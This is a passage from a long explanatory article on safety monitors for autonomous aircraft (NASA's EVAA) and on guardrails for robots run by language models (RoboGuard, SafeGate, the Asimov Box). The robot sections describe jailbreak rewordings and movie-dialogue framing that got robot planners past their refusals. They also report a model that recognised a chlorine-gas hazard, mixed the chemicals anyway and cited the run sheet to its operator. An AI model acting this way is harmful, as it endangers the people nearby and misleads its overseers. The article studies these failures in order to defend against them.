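| Air traffic | 5% chance of a collision that kills two people and destroys the drone | 0.05 × (2 × 1,000 + 10) | 100.5 |
| Ground | 90% chance that the drone hits the empty hillside | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |

The Moral Compass gives control to the air-traffic monitor. The drone turns left and will probably crash, but the people in the other aircraft are safe. Small changes to the example can reverse the decision.

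| Change to the example | Air-traffic consequence | Ground consequence | Which monitor gets control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.5 | 9 | Air traffic |
| A death has a weight of 50 instead of 1,000 | 5.5 | 9 | Ground |
| The chance of a collision is 0.4% instead of 5% | 8.0 | 9 | Ground |
| The hillside has a cabin, and a crash has a 20% chance of killing one person | 100.5 | 189 | Ground |

The second row uses the same software with a different weight for a death. With these probabilities, the decision reverses when that weight falls below 85. In the third row, the rules are the same but the estimate of the danger has changed, so a monitor with poor sensor data could fail to get control of the aircraft when it should, even if everyone agrees about the weights. The last row depends on the map, much as Arkin's governor depended on a map that included the cemetery. If the cabin is missing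 from the map, the ground monitor reports 9 instead of 189.

NASA's order of priorities could also be a strict ranking, in which any risk to a person takes priority over any amount of property damage. The drone would then crash into an empty hillside to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal collision. Weighting the priorities avoids this result, but someone has to decide how much a life is worth relative to a drone.

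Choosing the highest number can also lead to a worse manoeuvre. Suppose the air-traffic monitor reports 100, while the ground and geofence monitors report 60 each and both call for a right turn. The Moral Compass would choose the air-traffic monitor, although ignoring the other two has a combined consequence of 120. It might also give control to a monitor whose manoeuvre causes a crash when a steep climb would have avoided both hazards. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* includes a diagram of the second version with a step for ruling out manoeuvres according to their consequences, which could let the system find the climb.

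Two nearly equal consequences could create a different problem. If the air-traffic figure moved between 8 and 10 as new data arrived, control could pass back and forth, and the drone might dither like the Bristol robot. Nagarajan and colleagues warn about this kind of rapid switching between an untrusted function and its recovery. Engineers could test for it on a bench by setting up a near-tie and adding realistic sensor noise.

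### From bench to flight in 2017

NASA developed the first version of EVAA in a project called Traveler. *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, a 2016 presentation by Skoog, describes the project's long-term goal as an aircraft that responds to an emergency call by taking medical supplies to someone injured in the wilderness. It would plan its own route, find the person and land. The team planned to demonstrate part of such a mission in early 2018, without a radio link or a safety pilot.

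Skoog gives dates for the steps that led to the first flights.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | The team completed the functional requirements |
| January 2017 | They installed the research processor in the aircraft |
| February 2017 | They completed the design |
| March 2017 | They finished the code, the HIL simulation and flights to measure how the aircraft handled |
| May 2017 | They finished integrated verification and validation, and began flying EVAA |

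The bench connected the aircraft's flight controls and the processor that ran EVAA to the team's development environment. The team could therefore test whether EVAA ran fast enough on that processor and whether its requests reached the real flight controls in a usable form.

The team finished the HIL simulation about two months before the first EVAA flights and completed the integrated checks in between. They had also measured the aircraft's handling in flights that did not rely on EVAA, because each monitor has to predict how much room a turn or climb will need.

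Skoog's presentation doesn't list the faults the bench exposed or the results EVAA had to achieve before it could fly. The dates show that HIL testing was a formal step in the programme, but not how demanding it was.

In the first phase, the team wanted to see how monitors that had no information about one another would interact through the Moral Compass. On the test flights, control passed between the geofence, ground collision avoidance and a program that followed waypoints. The course included a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. Skoog lists resolving conflicts between monitors among the accomplishments.

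These flights are the best evidence that the Moral Compass can hand control from one monitor to another on a real aircraft. Skoog doesn't report the number of runs or the miss distances, so we can't tell how reliable the handover is. The published flight diagram shows no other aircraft and nobody on the ground. The conflicts were between staying on course, staying within permitted airspace and avoiding an obstacle. The flights did not test the choice in the delivery-drone example between losing the drone and endangering people.

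### A second phase without flights

The second phase, called Resilient Autonomy, brought in the FAA and the US Department of Defense. In 2018, the contractor MTSI agreed to write code for EVAA, according to GovConWire's *MTSI to Help NASA Establish Framework for FAA Certification of Autonomous Aircraft* (2018). The team planned to fly it on the HQ-90, an unpiloted aircraft that takes off vertically, weighs about 120 pounds and can fly for at least 12 hours.

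They divided the work into four builds:

1. EVAA receives data from the aircraft's sensors but can't control anything.
2. An operator throws a switch, and EVAA flies an avoidance manoeuvre.
3. EVAA decides for itself when to avoid the ground or another aircraft.
4. The team adds forced landing, airspace limits, route planning and health monitors.

This order separates the causes of failure. If the aircraft turns too slowly in the second build, the problem can't be a bad decision by the software, because a person made the decision. Nelson Brown, the project's chief engineer, told NASA that the team would also use the second build's manoeuvres to learn how the aircraft and its autopilot behaved, then build the models that predict how much space an escape needs.

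The team was preparing to fly the second build when California ordered people to stay at home in 2020. They moved to simulators, where EVAA was flying the manoeuvres by early May. For one demonstration, the software lead, Ethan Williams, flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick at home while officials watched by video call. EVAA ran on its real flight hardware, connected to the commercial flight simulator X-Plane, which produced the sensor signals. EVAA interrupted Williams when it detected a hazard.

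This was still a HIL test, but it used less real hardware than the 2017 bench. X-Plane simulated the autopilot as well as the aircraft, so the test could not show how a real autopilot would respond to EVAA's commands. Williams also had to do the work of a pilot and several ground staff at once, which Skoog said would not be the team's normal arrangement.

Simulation let the project continue, and the team tried EVAA on several types of aircraft. They also rewrote the monitors to share code. By May 2021, the same collision-avoidance program handled terrain, obstacles, other aircraft and airspace limits. Skoog estimated that the team could add a weather monitor to the simulator in less than four weeks.

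Shared code means less software to check, but it also weakens the argument for separate monitors. If the shared code contains an error in how it predicts a turn, the ground and air-traffic monitors may have the same fault. Testers could put one such error into the shared code and see whether the integrity manager catches it.

In spring 2021, Norris and Warwick reported in *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft* that NASA was finishing its simulator tests and expected to use a pair of HQ-90s for flight tests. NASA later confirmed that the pandemic had kept the team from completing the flight tests.

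NASA nevertheless concluded from the simulations that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small unmanned aircraft. It also concluded that, in rural and wilderness areas, the forced-landing system was at least as safe as a human pilot who can see the aircraft. Staff inspected many of the forced-landing results in the field. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the project's report, adds that EVAA could resolve several hazards at once and handle highly complex situations in a way that "could exceed human capabilities".

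The collision result is plausible for the encounters the team simulated, but the rate depends on how accurately the simulator represented sensors, wind and the aircraft's response. The second build would have measured part of that response in flight. Without those flights, the predictions behind the collision-avoidance results had less support from the real HQ-90 than the team intended.

The forced-landing claim has somewhat more support because people inspected results on the ground. An inspector can see that a proposed landing site is a flat field, but a flight is needed to show that a gliding aircraft can reach it and stop before the fence. The claim about exceeding human capabilities has the least support, since testing it would require pilots to face the same complicated conflicts, preferably with real sensors and real time pressure.

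### EVAA on two helicopters

EVAA flew again, on two helicopters built by Sikorsky that stood in for future air taxis. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes 23 missions between March 2022 and October 2023, totaling 71.7 flight hours. EVAA, renamed "middleware", connected NASA's experimental traffic-avoidance programs to the helicopters' controls and steered both aircraft into planned encounters.

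The team used simulators throughout development, then tested on the aircraft before each set of flights. For the final checks, a helicopter sat on the ground in hardware-in-the-loop mode. Its own computers ran the real software while a large screen in front of the cockpit showed the crew a simulated view.

| | 2017 bench | 2020 X-Plane demonstration | Helicopter ground tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAA's processor | Real | Real | Real |
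| Autopilot or flight controls | Real | Simulated | Real |
| Aircraft | Simulated | Simulated | Real, but its flight was simulated |
| Flights afterwards | Yes | No | Yes |

Only one avoidance program was active at a time, so these flights did not test the Moral Compass's ability to settle conflicts between programs. In one test of ground collision avoidance, a helicopter descended towards Long Island Sound at 1,100 feet per minute. In the other, it approached a virtual wall 3,000 feet high. These tests tried the ground monitor in flight rather than only in simulation, but two runs are too few to establish how often it would fail.

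The campaign also exposed delays in traffic data that would matter to any system like EVAA. Each helicopter could receive radio broadcasts giving the position of other aircraft. During the first flights with both helicopters, some of those reports arrived 10 to 45 seconds late, mainly because the team had implemented a data interface incorrectly. At 90 knots, a helicopter travels about 460 metres in 10 seconds and more than 2 kilometres in 45. The traffic-avoidance program defined a near collision as passing within about 150 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically. A monitor using such old data could report a negligible consequence just before a collision, and the Moral Compass would then not give it control.

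On the first automatic approach, the software overestimated a helicopter's altitude, so the aircraft did not level off at the intended 30 feet. The overestimate came from a mismatch between two ways of measuring altitude, together with an error in the navigation system. The crew corrected the problem during the manoeuvre, and the team later raised the target to 100 feet. In the earlier example of a descending aircraft, a 50-foot error would use up the 40-foot margin and leave the aircraft 10 feet too low to recover.

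A third problem appeared in the simulators as well as in flight. EVAA adjusted the helicopters' speed so tightly to keep them on schedule that their noses sometimes moved up and down by 5 or 6 degrees about every five seconds. The team could study this oscillation on the ground and add a controller that reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Sikorsky's control system protected the crew throughout. It was built to the highest assurance level for flight software and could reject unsafe commands from NASA's less rigorously developed programs. It therefore served as a run-time assurance system, with EVAA as untrusted software. This let the team change EVAA quickly, but an operational version would have to meet a higher standard if it were the last protection against a crash.

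### Shield AI's flights

Skoog later began leading Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which is working with the defence company Shield AI on a multi-monitor system that follows the 2021 standard. The system sits between Hivemind, Shield AI's mission software, and the aircraft's flight controls. *Resilient Shield*, a Shield AI blog post (Logan, 2025), reports three sets of flights in 2025.

| Month | Aircraft | What the company reports |
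|---|---|---|
| June | Cessna 170 light aircraft | The ground monitor gave "Pull Up" warnings about simulated terrain |
| August | Believer, a remote-control aircraft | Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain, and the ground monitor intervened |
| November | Bearhawk 5 light aircraft | A second monitor kept the aircraft away from traffic in four types of encounter, and both monitors operated in a combined test |

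In June, the system only gave warnings. The August flights tested run-time assurance in its intended role, with a trusted monitor overriding an autonomous controller. In the combined test in November, the aircraft had traffic on its right and terrain to avoid, so it turned left and climbed. This test came closest to the Moral Compass's task because the aircraft had to respond to both hazards.

That manoeuvre apparently avoided both hazards, so the system did not have to accept one kind of harm to prevent another. A good pilot would find such a manoeuvre, but a system that simply obeyed one monitor might miss it. However, the test provides little evidence of how the system would behave if every option hurt someone or destroyed something. Logan gives no failure rates or distances between aircraft, and all the results come from the company selling the system. Shield AI planned to add a monitor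 for last-moment air collisions and to offer the system to customers by mid-2026.

### Earning trust and choosing the weights

Skoog compares certifying an autonomous aircraft to raising a child. A parent holds a toddler's hand near a road because the child doesn't know what is dangerous. A remote pilot does much the same through the radio link to a drone. Years later, after seeing the child follow the rules, the parent hands over the car keys. Skoog told Aviation Week that testers could build a similar record for EVAA by putting it in many hazardous situations, in simulations and in flight, and checking that it obeys its rules of behavior. Regulators and the public could then decide whether they trust it as much as a human.

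The comparison with a teenage driver is imperfect because software may not generalise in the familiar ways people do. A parent who sees a teenager brake for a cyclist can reasonably expect the same for a horse, but software may handle a thousand hills correctly and fail at the first one with a wire strung across it. EVAA's design partly addresses this problem. Each monitor has a narrow task, and the same data and rules should always produce the same decision, so engineers can replay a failure and find its cause. They can also examine the rules directly.

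Even so, the record has to include conflicts, in which more than one monitor requests control. A thousand flights in which only the ground monitor requests it would reveal almost nothing about them. Skoog did not say how much evidence would be enough, only that the team would bring it forward "whenever we get to that point". The public record of conflicts on real aircraft is still thin, consisting mainly of the 2017 flights and, for a related system, the November 2025 test.

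A record showing that an aircraft obeyed its rules also doesn't show that the rules are right. Skoog emphasises that the architecture doesn't dictate the weights, which would be supplied by a regulator or whoever has authority over the airspace. The engineers then don't have to decide the value of a life, and the people who do can publish their decision and change it without rewriting the monitors. Graham Warwick, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that a drone could follow one set of rules over empty country in Oklahoma and load stricter rules on noise and privacy as it entered Tulsa.

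One reader responded that moral compasses are "geographically diverse" and asked about a compass defined by Nazis or al-Qaeda. EVAA would apply the weights from such a compass just as it would any others. If someone set the weight of a human life to zero in the delivery-drone example, the air-traffic monitor's consequence would fall from 100.5 to 0.5, and the drone would turn towards the light aircraft to save itself. Vanderelst and Winfield made a similar point at Bristol by changing one line of an ethical robot's code. Restricting access to the rules could prevent tampering, but it would not help if the legitimate authority chose bad weights.

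More ordinary disagreements are also likely. A drone operator may want to give a high weight to losing an expensive aircraft, while people living under its route would prefer a low one. Both sides could agree that people come before property and still disagree about how much risk to a person justifies destroying the drone.

The outcome depends on the consequence each monitor calculates, as well as on the weights. If one supplier's monitor estimates a 20% chance of disaster where another's would estimate 5%, the first will get control more often under the same rules. A regulator would therefore need to approve the weights and also check the monitors' estimates against a common set of test cases.

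Changing the weights may also make some earlier test results obsolete. Measurements of how quickly EVAA responds and how tightly the aircraft turns would still apply, but results showing which monitor took priority in a conflict might not, because the delivery drone made the opposite choice when one weight changed. Testers could rerun thousands of those conflicts in simulation overnight, then repeat the closest ones on the bench before the drone flew with the new weights.

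## Guardrails for robots run by language models

Each monitor in NASA's aircraft checks for one known hazard. A robot run by a language model is harder to protect, because nobody can list everything people might ask it to do. When a user says "tidy the ward", the model turns this into actions such as "go to the corridor" and "pick up the cup", which the robot's ordinary software carries out. The company that made the model has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests, but robotics researchers still add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that screen its plans or actions.

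### Why refusals do not carry over

A chatbot can treat almost any request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous, but whether a command to a robot is harmful can depend on what is in the room. George Pappas, senior author of an April 2026 paper on the subject in Science Robotics, gave Penn Engineering the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but not over someone's hand. The command "pour the water" is the same in both cases, so a model that has only learned to spot harmful words would have no reason to refuse it.

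Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, found a similar weakness in four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and would receive accurate descriptions of what the robot saw, then asked it to rate a list of tasks. Of the 31 harmful tasks, Microsoft's Copilot rated one acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four rejected a task named "sexual predation", but two accepted one described as photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

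The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids into a corner, with no mention of permission. A nurse might reasonably order the hospital robot to move an empty wheelchair that nobody needs, but the same order would strand a patient who needs the chair to reach the toilet.

Those chatbots are now old, and newer models refuse more. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The planner refused almost 99% of harmful requests in plain wording, but it complied with 92% when the team worded them to get past its refusals. The user's words go straight into the planner, so a user who chooses them cleverly can change its decision. An outside guardrail can judge a plan without reading those words, and engineers can change the guardrail's rules without retraining the planner.

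Ravichandran and colleagues built a guardrail of this kind, called RoboGuard. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which screens the user's command before the robot makes a plan. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "runtime governance" framework that keeps checking while the robot acts. The three teams tested their systems in very different ways.

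| | Text | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot ratings (Azeem and colleagues) | 31 harmful tasks, four chatbots | None | None |
| RoboGuard | None | 210 runs for each type of request | 35 harmful tasks and 10 safe ones |
| SafeGate | 230 commands | 30 scenarios | Demonstrations without counts |
| Runtime governance | None | 1,000 trials for each method and task | None |

### RoboGuard

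RoboGuard starts from general rules in plain English. The main tests used three: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. It applies them to the robot's surroundings in four steps:

1. The robot builds a map of the places it can drive to and the objects and people near each one.
2. A second language model reads the rules, the map and a list of the robot's possible actions. It writes constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must happen always, never or eventually. This model does not see the user's request.
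3. A program translates the planner's proposed actions into the same language and checks them against the constraints.
4. If the plan satisfies every constraint, the robot can carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard rejects the plan and holds the robot to the constraints.

Suppose the hospital robot's map includes a restricted X-ray room. The second model might write

G(!goto(xray_room))

where G means "always" and ! means "not". A plan that takes a short cut through the X-ray room fails the check. A rule against blocking an emergency exit is harder to write, because the robot may need to pass the exit. RoboGuard's instructions suggest a constraint of the form

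G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit)))

where F means "eventually". Whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must later do something else. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot that blocked the exit for an hour before leaving would satisfy it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit situations where safety depends on exactly how the robot moves.

Step 3 provably never approves a plan that breaks the constraints, so failures come from missing or incorrect constraints, for example when the second model does not recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, removing that model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4.3% to 12.8%.

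For the simulated tests, the team wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as entering a restricted area or driving into someone, and tried each version in three environments, for a total of 210 runs. When the team worded the requests to get past refusals, RoboGuard cut their success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate rose to 5.2% when the team designed requests with full knowledge of RoboGuard's internal state.

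For these simulations, the team took maps that a robot had made of real places, added and removed items, and gave the maps to RoboGuard as text. This tested whether RoboGuard drew the right conclusions from a correct map. The simulations had no virtual wheels or cameras, so they did not test whether a robot could produce such a map.

The physical trials used a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot that built its own map with a camera and a laser scanner. The harmful requests succeeded in all 35 tasks without RoboGuard and in none with it, and the robot still completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard running. The team thinks RoboGuard did better here than in simulation because the simulated scenes were harder. Luck could also explain the difference, since a guardrail that fails 2.3% of the time has about a 44% chance of no failures in 35 independent tasks.

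One physical trial gives better evidence of how the parts work together. The planner was told to find a person and drive into them. The map showed no people yet, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. When the robot detected someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote one and blocked the approach. For this to work, the detector had to recognise the person, the mapping software had to place them correctly, and the check had to finish before the robot reached them. In the Bristol trials, by contrast, external tracking systems located the "person" for the robot.

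The trial also shows that RoboGuard depends on perception. If the robot had not detected the person, there would have been no constraint. In the team's measurements, each check used one call to a language model and about 4,330 tokens (words or pieces of words). These figures don't show how far the robot travels while it waits for a check.

The safe tasks, such as finding a lost computer or counting chairs, were easy in that none required the robot to approach a person. A hospital robot has to approach a patient to bring her a blanket, and a constraint that keeps it away from her would stop it from doing so. The ten successes don't show whether RoboGuard can tell a helpful approach from a harmful one.

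Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, describe a simpler check that doesn't need to recognise anyone. When the language model proposes driving forward a distance d, a laser scanner measures the distance l to the nearest obstacle in each direction close to the robot's heading. The move can go ahead only if

l − d ≥ s

in every one of those directions, where s is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.3 m and an obstacle 1 m ahead, a 0.6 m move passes and a 0.8 m move fails. The model can retry up to three times before the robot abandons the mission. This rule treats a patient and a wall alike, which is enough to avoid hitting either, but it can't protect the patient's privacy or her wheelchair. It also measures the distances before the move, so someone could still step in front of the robot afterwards.

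### SafeGate

Some commands are too vague to judge, however good the rules are. Obi and colleagues give the example "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The daughter could be 30 years old or three. SafeGate handles such a command in six stages:

1. A language model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangerous after-effects. It considers the command alone, then the surroundings, then the user. It has to report missing information, such as the daughter's age, instead of assuming that all is well.
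2. Software matches each hazard to a template written in advance by people, which states how to prevent it. The templates draw on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots.
3. A fixed set of rules makes the decision. SafeGate rejects a command with a serious hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers if important information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise, it authorises the task.
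4. For an authorised task, SafeGate combines the conditions from the templates into a "task safety contract".
5. The robot's planner writes a plan, and a program works through it on paper, so to speak, checking the contract at every step.
6. A monitor checks the contract again while the robot acts.

The contract has three kinds of condition. A guard must be true before a particular action, an invariant must be true throughout the task, and an abort condition stops the robot if it becomes true. If the daughter is 30, the contract might require the lid to be closed before the robot picks up the cup (a guard), require the cup to stay upright throughout the task (an invariant), and stop the robot if a child comes within a metre (an abort condition). After any violation, the robot stays stopped, and the planner can't override the stop.

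The monitor checks only before and after each action. "Go to the bedroom" could be a single action lasting ten seconds. If a child stepped into the hallway after three seconds, a robot moving at 0.8 m/s would travel another 5.6 metres in the seven seconds before the next check. SafeGate would therefore need either much shorter actions or a separate collision-avoidance system.

The text benchmark tested only the first three stages. Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two language models instructed to judge safety, and with two guardrails that check fixed constraints, RoboGuard and SELP.

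| System | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Safe commands accepted (of 83) | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 | 28% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 10 | 72% |
| SELP | 26 | 71 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 | Cannot defer |

Both language models also blocked every unsafe command, so SafeGate's advantage over them was letting more safe commands through. It asked for clarification about ambiguous commands much less often than they did. That makes it less annoying to use, but SafeGate made a decision on most commands that the experts had labelled as needing more information. Obi and colleagues say its deferrals need further work.

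RoboGuard's result is very different from the 2.3% in its own tests, and neither figure is a general failure rate. Its own tests checked whether it could stop plans that broke three broad rules. The SafeGate benchmark included commands that were dangerous because of missing information or later consequences, and RoboGuard could not ask questions before judging them. SafeGate's developers also created the benchmark, so it may favour the hazards they had in mind.

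In the simulated scenarios, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks and RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The scenarios included no safe tasks, so a system that blocked everything would have matched SafeGate's score. SafeGate also stopped each task before the simulated robot moved, so the simulation did not test SafeGate's contracts or monitor.

Obi and colleagues therefore tested these safeguards only on the physical robot, and they report only qualitative results. They say that the templates helped to detect and prevent unsafe commands, that SafeGate asked the user to create a template for an unfamiliar hazard, and that the invariants provided "a useful runtime shield". They don't say how many tasks they ran or how many failed.

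The demonstrations still establish that the contracts can run on a real robot. To check "the cup is upright", the monitor needs a corresponding signal from the robot, and connecting the two takes engineering work that the text benchmark skipped. The demonstrations provide much less evidence about perception, because a few successes don't show how often the robot would misjudge the cup. The monitor was evidently fast enough for the tasks shown, but nobody can calculate a safe speed without measured delays. Obi and colleagues could have learned much more by repeating one task 50 times, opening the lid in half of the runs and counting how often the robot stopped.

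### Checking during execution

Qin and colleagues designed their framework on the assumption that some approved actions will go wrong. It divides the robot's abilities into packages such as "grasp object", each with a description of its risks, the permissions it needs and how to reverse it. When the language model requests an ability, an admission check determines whether the robot may use it in the current setting. A policy check can then allow the request, refuse it, refer it to a person or change it, for example by reducing the speed.

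While the robot acts, a "watcher" compares its sensor data with the limits. If it detects a violation, a recovery manager can pause the robot, have it try again, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. This resembles run-time assurance in aircraft but offers more possible responses. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm fetches an object from a shared workspace. The framework lowers the arm's speed and grip force, pauses it when someone comes close, and lets it continue once the person leaves.

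Rollback, or returning to a safe state, is harder for a robot than for a computer program because some physical effects, such as spilled coffee, can't be undone. In the simulated trials, rollback succeeded only 53% of the time.

Qin and colleagues compared the framework with several alternatives, including their own imitation of RoboGuard.

| Result in simulation | No guardrail | RoboGuard imitation | Full framework |
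|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during execution | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations after which the robot carried on unsafely | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries after a failure | 33.4% | 38.3% | 90.7% |

The first row suggests that checking permissions in advance works equally well with or without a watcher. The other rows give reasonable support for continuing to check, but the comparison is unfair to RoboGuard. The imitation RoboGuard could not respond to changes during a task, whereas the real one wrote a new constraint when the Jackal found a person.

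The 61.3% detection rate is also weak evidence of how well real sensors would work. The simulated watcher detects each violation with a probability that the researchers chose in advance (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the setting). These average 0.6, so the result mostly reflects the researchers' own assumption. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show that detection rises to 96.4% when they set the probability to 1. A real watcher that sensitive would probably also raise more false alarms, and researchers would need real sensor data to measure how many.

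The watcher did worst at detecting people who came too close. It detected only 25% of these cases, compared with 76% of cases where an action did not achieve its intended result. It ignored people except in the setting for shared spaces, a limit the researchers describe as a design choice. In a hospital, someone would have to decide whether the linen store counts as a shared space, because if it didn't, the watcher would ignore a cleaner who walked in at night.

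The timing results have a similar limitation. The checks before an action took less than a microsecond in 99% of cases, because they only compared values already in memory. Qin and colleagues estimate that sending a message through a real robot's software would add 100 to 500 microseconds, over a hundred times as long as the checks themselves. Recognising a person in a camera image takes longer still. They have left trials on real robots for later. A HIL bench would be a sensible next step, with the framework running on a robot's own computer and a simulated person stepping into the robot's path.

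### Prompts, robots and certification

The safety test by Azeem and colleagues, published in the International Journal of Social Robotics, used chatbots but no robots. The chatbots filled in a table, rating whether each task was acceptable and how difficult it would be. The researchers ran each task once with the acceptability question and once without it. The study still attracted attention as a test of robots, and in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement Lindahl (2025) wrote that robots powered by popular AI models had failed safety tests.

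This was enough for the researchers' standard, under which a system is unsafe if it approves even one harmful task. They compare it to grounding an aircraft design when a critical part fails in the first few tests. But one run per task can't show how often a chatbot would approve it, and a rating can't show whether the robot could carry out the task or whether its other safety systems would intervene. The prompts let the researchers cover a wide range of harms, including blackmail and identity theft, while the Jackal faced only seven types of harmful request, which did not include taking someone's wheelchair.

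The researchers call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*. They also warn against letting a language model be the only system controlling a physical robot. Rumaisa Azeem said that an AI system directing a robot around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug.

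The Science Robotics paper calls for more thorough safety frameworks. Alexander Robey, its first author, told Penn Engineering that robots could once simply shut down at preset limits, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. The researchers recommend written rules, checks at several stages, and training robots' AI on data about which actions are safe in which situations.

RoboGuard's two results, 2.3% on its developers' own tests and 39% on a competitor's, strengthen the case for independent certification. A certifier could give every guardrail the same tasks, keep some of them secret until the test, and require a minimum number of runs on a physical robot. A good first task would be to order each robot to move a wheelchair into the corner, sometimes when the wheelchair is spare and sometimes when a patient in the room needs it. The certifier could then count how often the robot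 makes the wrong choice.

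## Princeton's Asimov Box

RoboGuard keeps the user's words away from the model that writes its constraints, but it is a program, so someone with access to the robot's software could remove it. The Asimov Box, which Glaser and colleagues presented in April 2026, puts the check in a separate unit. It is meant to stop people from turning civilian robots to harmful uses. In autumn 2025, Princeton's Keller Center gave the project a seed grant to develop a prototype, through a programme that provides up to $50,000.

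### Two sides and a one-way link

The robot's language model sits on the "black side" of a one-way link, and the unit that checks its commands sits on the "red side". The red side can pass, amend or drop a command, but it never receives the user's request.

The design assumes that a model built to be helpful can't also judge whether its actions are safe. In one case Penn Engineering describes, framing the instructions as movie dialogue got a chatbot to deliver an explosive device. Newer models can fail without being tricked. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark from November, models flagged the hazard before acting in 55% of the unsafe runs in a robot simulator. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway, and told the operator that the run sheet called for it. A checker that never receives the instruction can't be influenced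 by it, although the benchmark doesn't test whether such a checker would have stopped the pouring.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* applies a similar idea in software. In that 2026 system, the planner explains how its plan avoids each harm, but the judge never receives the explanation.

The one-way link does not by itself keep the user's request from the red side, because it carries data from the black side to the red side. It prevents replies, so the robot's model can't learn over the link why the red side refused a plan and then work around the reason. Keeping the request out depends on what the link can carry. If commands may contain free text, a manipulated model could write "pick up the harmless aluminum cube", and a language model on the red side might accept the description. A link that carries only a fixed list of actions and object numbers,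 such as "pick up object 7", leaves much less room for persuasion.

Hiding the request can also make legitimate and malicious uses hard to distinguish. A technician who wants a uranium sample moved to a shielded store and a thief who wants it moved to a van may produce nearly the same commands. The red side would need rules about places and permissions to tell them apart.

### The source in warhead inspections

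Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, pointed out that civilian and military versions of modern technology can look identical, and asked whether robots could "indicate & guarantee" good intentions. The proposed answer is based on ideas from nuclear arms control.

A country that has promised to dismantle a warhead might present a fake. Inspectors can check an object by measuring its gamma radiation, but the measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. An "information barrier" protects these secrets by keeping the data inside a device that displays only a pass or a fail. One such device, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, compares the object's radiation with a template recorded from a trusted item. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*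 (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with a red side that handles all the sensitive data and a black side that lets only non-sensitive messages through. Each side has its own tamper-indicating case, and the circuit boards lie at an angle that makes them easier to X-ray.

The Asimov Box reuses this split, but its barrier has to keep the user's influence out, whereas the barrier in TRIS keeps secrets from leaving the red side.

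Nuclear inspectors have found it very hard to trust such devices. The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that no hidden switch turns a fail into a pass. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that no system had met both demands after thirty years of research. They built a device around an Apple IIe, a home computer whose processor has only about 4,200 transistors. The chip's designers in the 1970s could not have planned to rig a device that did not yet exist. This approach would be difficult for the Asimov Box, because a language model can't run on an Apple IIe. A red side that only compared commands with fixed rules could use much simpler electronics.

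Sandia News' *Global Security* reports that 3G-TRIS has since recorded a template from a nuclear weapon component at the Pantex plant in Texas and matched it to a later measurement of the same type of component. This is good evidence that the measurement works, but a suspicious foreign government would still want to take the device apart.

A robot's owner and the public have a similar conflict, because the owner doesn't want the box to spy or block honest work, and the public doesn't want the owner to be able to disable it. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the host supply the red side's hardware and the inspectors supply its firmware, the program built into it. For a robot, the manufacturer might build the red side and a regulator supply its rules.

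### The KnowDanger procedure

The team's checking procedure is called KnowDanger. Suppose a user says, "Put the metal cube in the shipping container."

1. The robot's language model turns the request into an action plan.
2. KnowDanger checks the plan for safety. If the plan is safe and the check leaves no important uncertainty, the robot carries it out.
3. If the plan is unsafe, or KnowDanger can't verify it, the command ends in a "silent drop".
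4. If the check is uncertain, KnowDanger selects a physical test and has the robot perform it.
5. The new observation updates the description of the surroundings, and the procedure returns to step 2.

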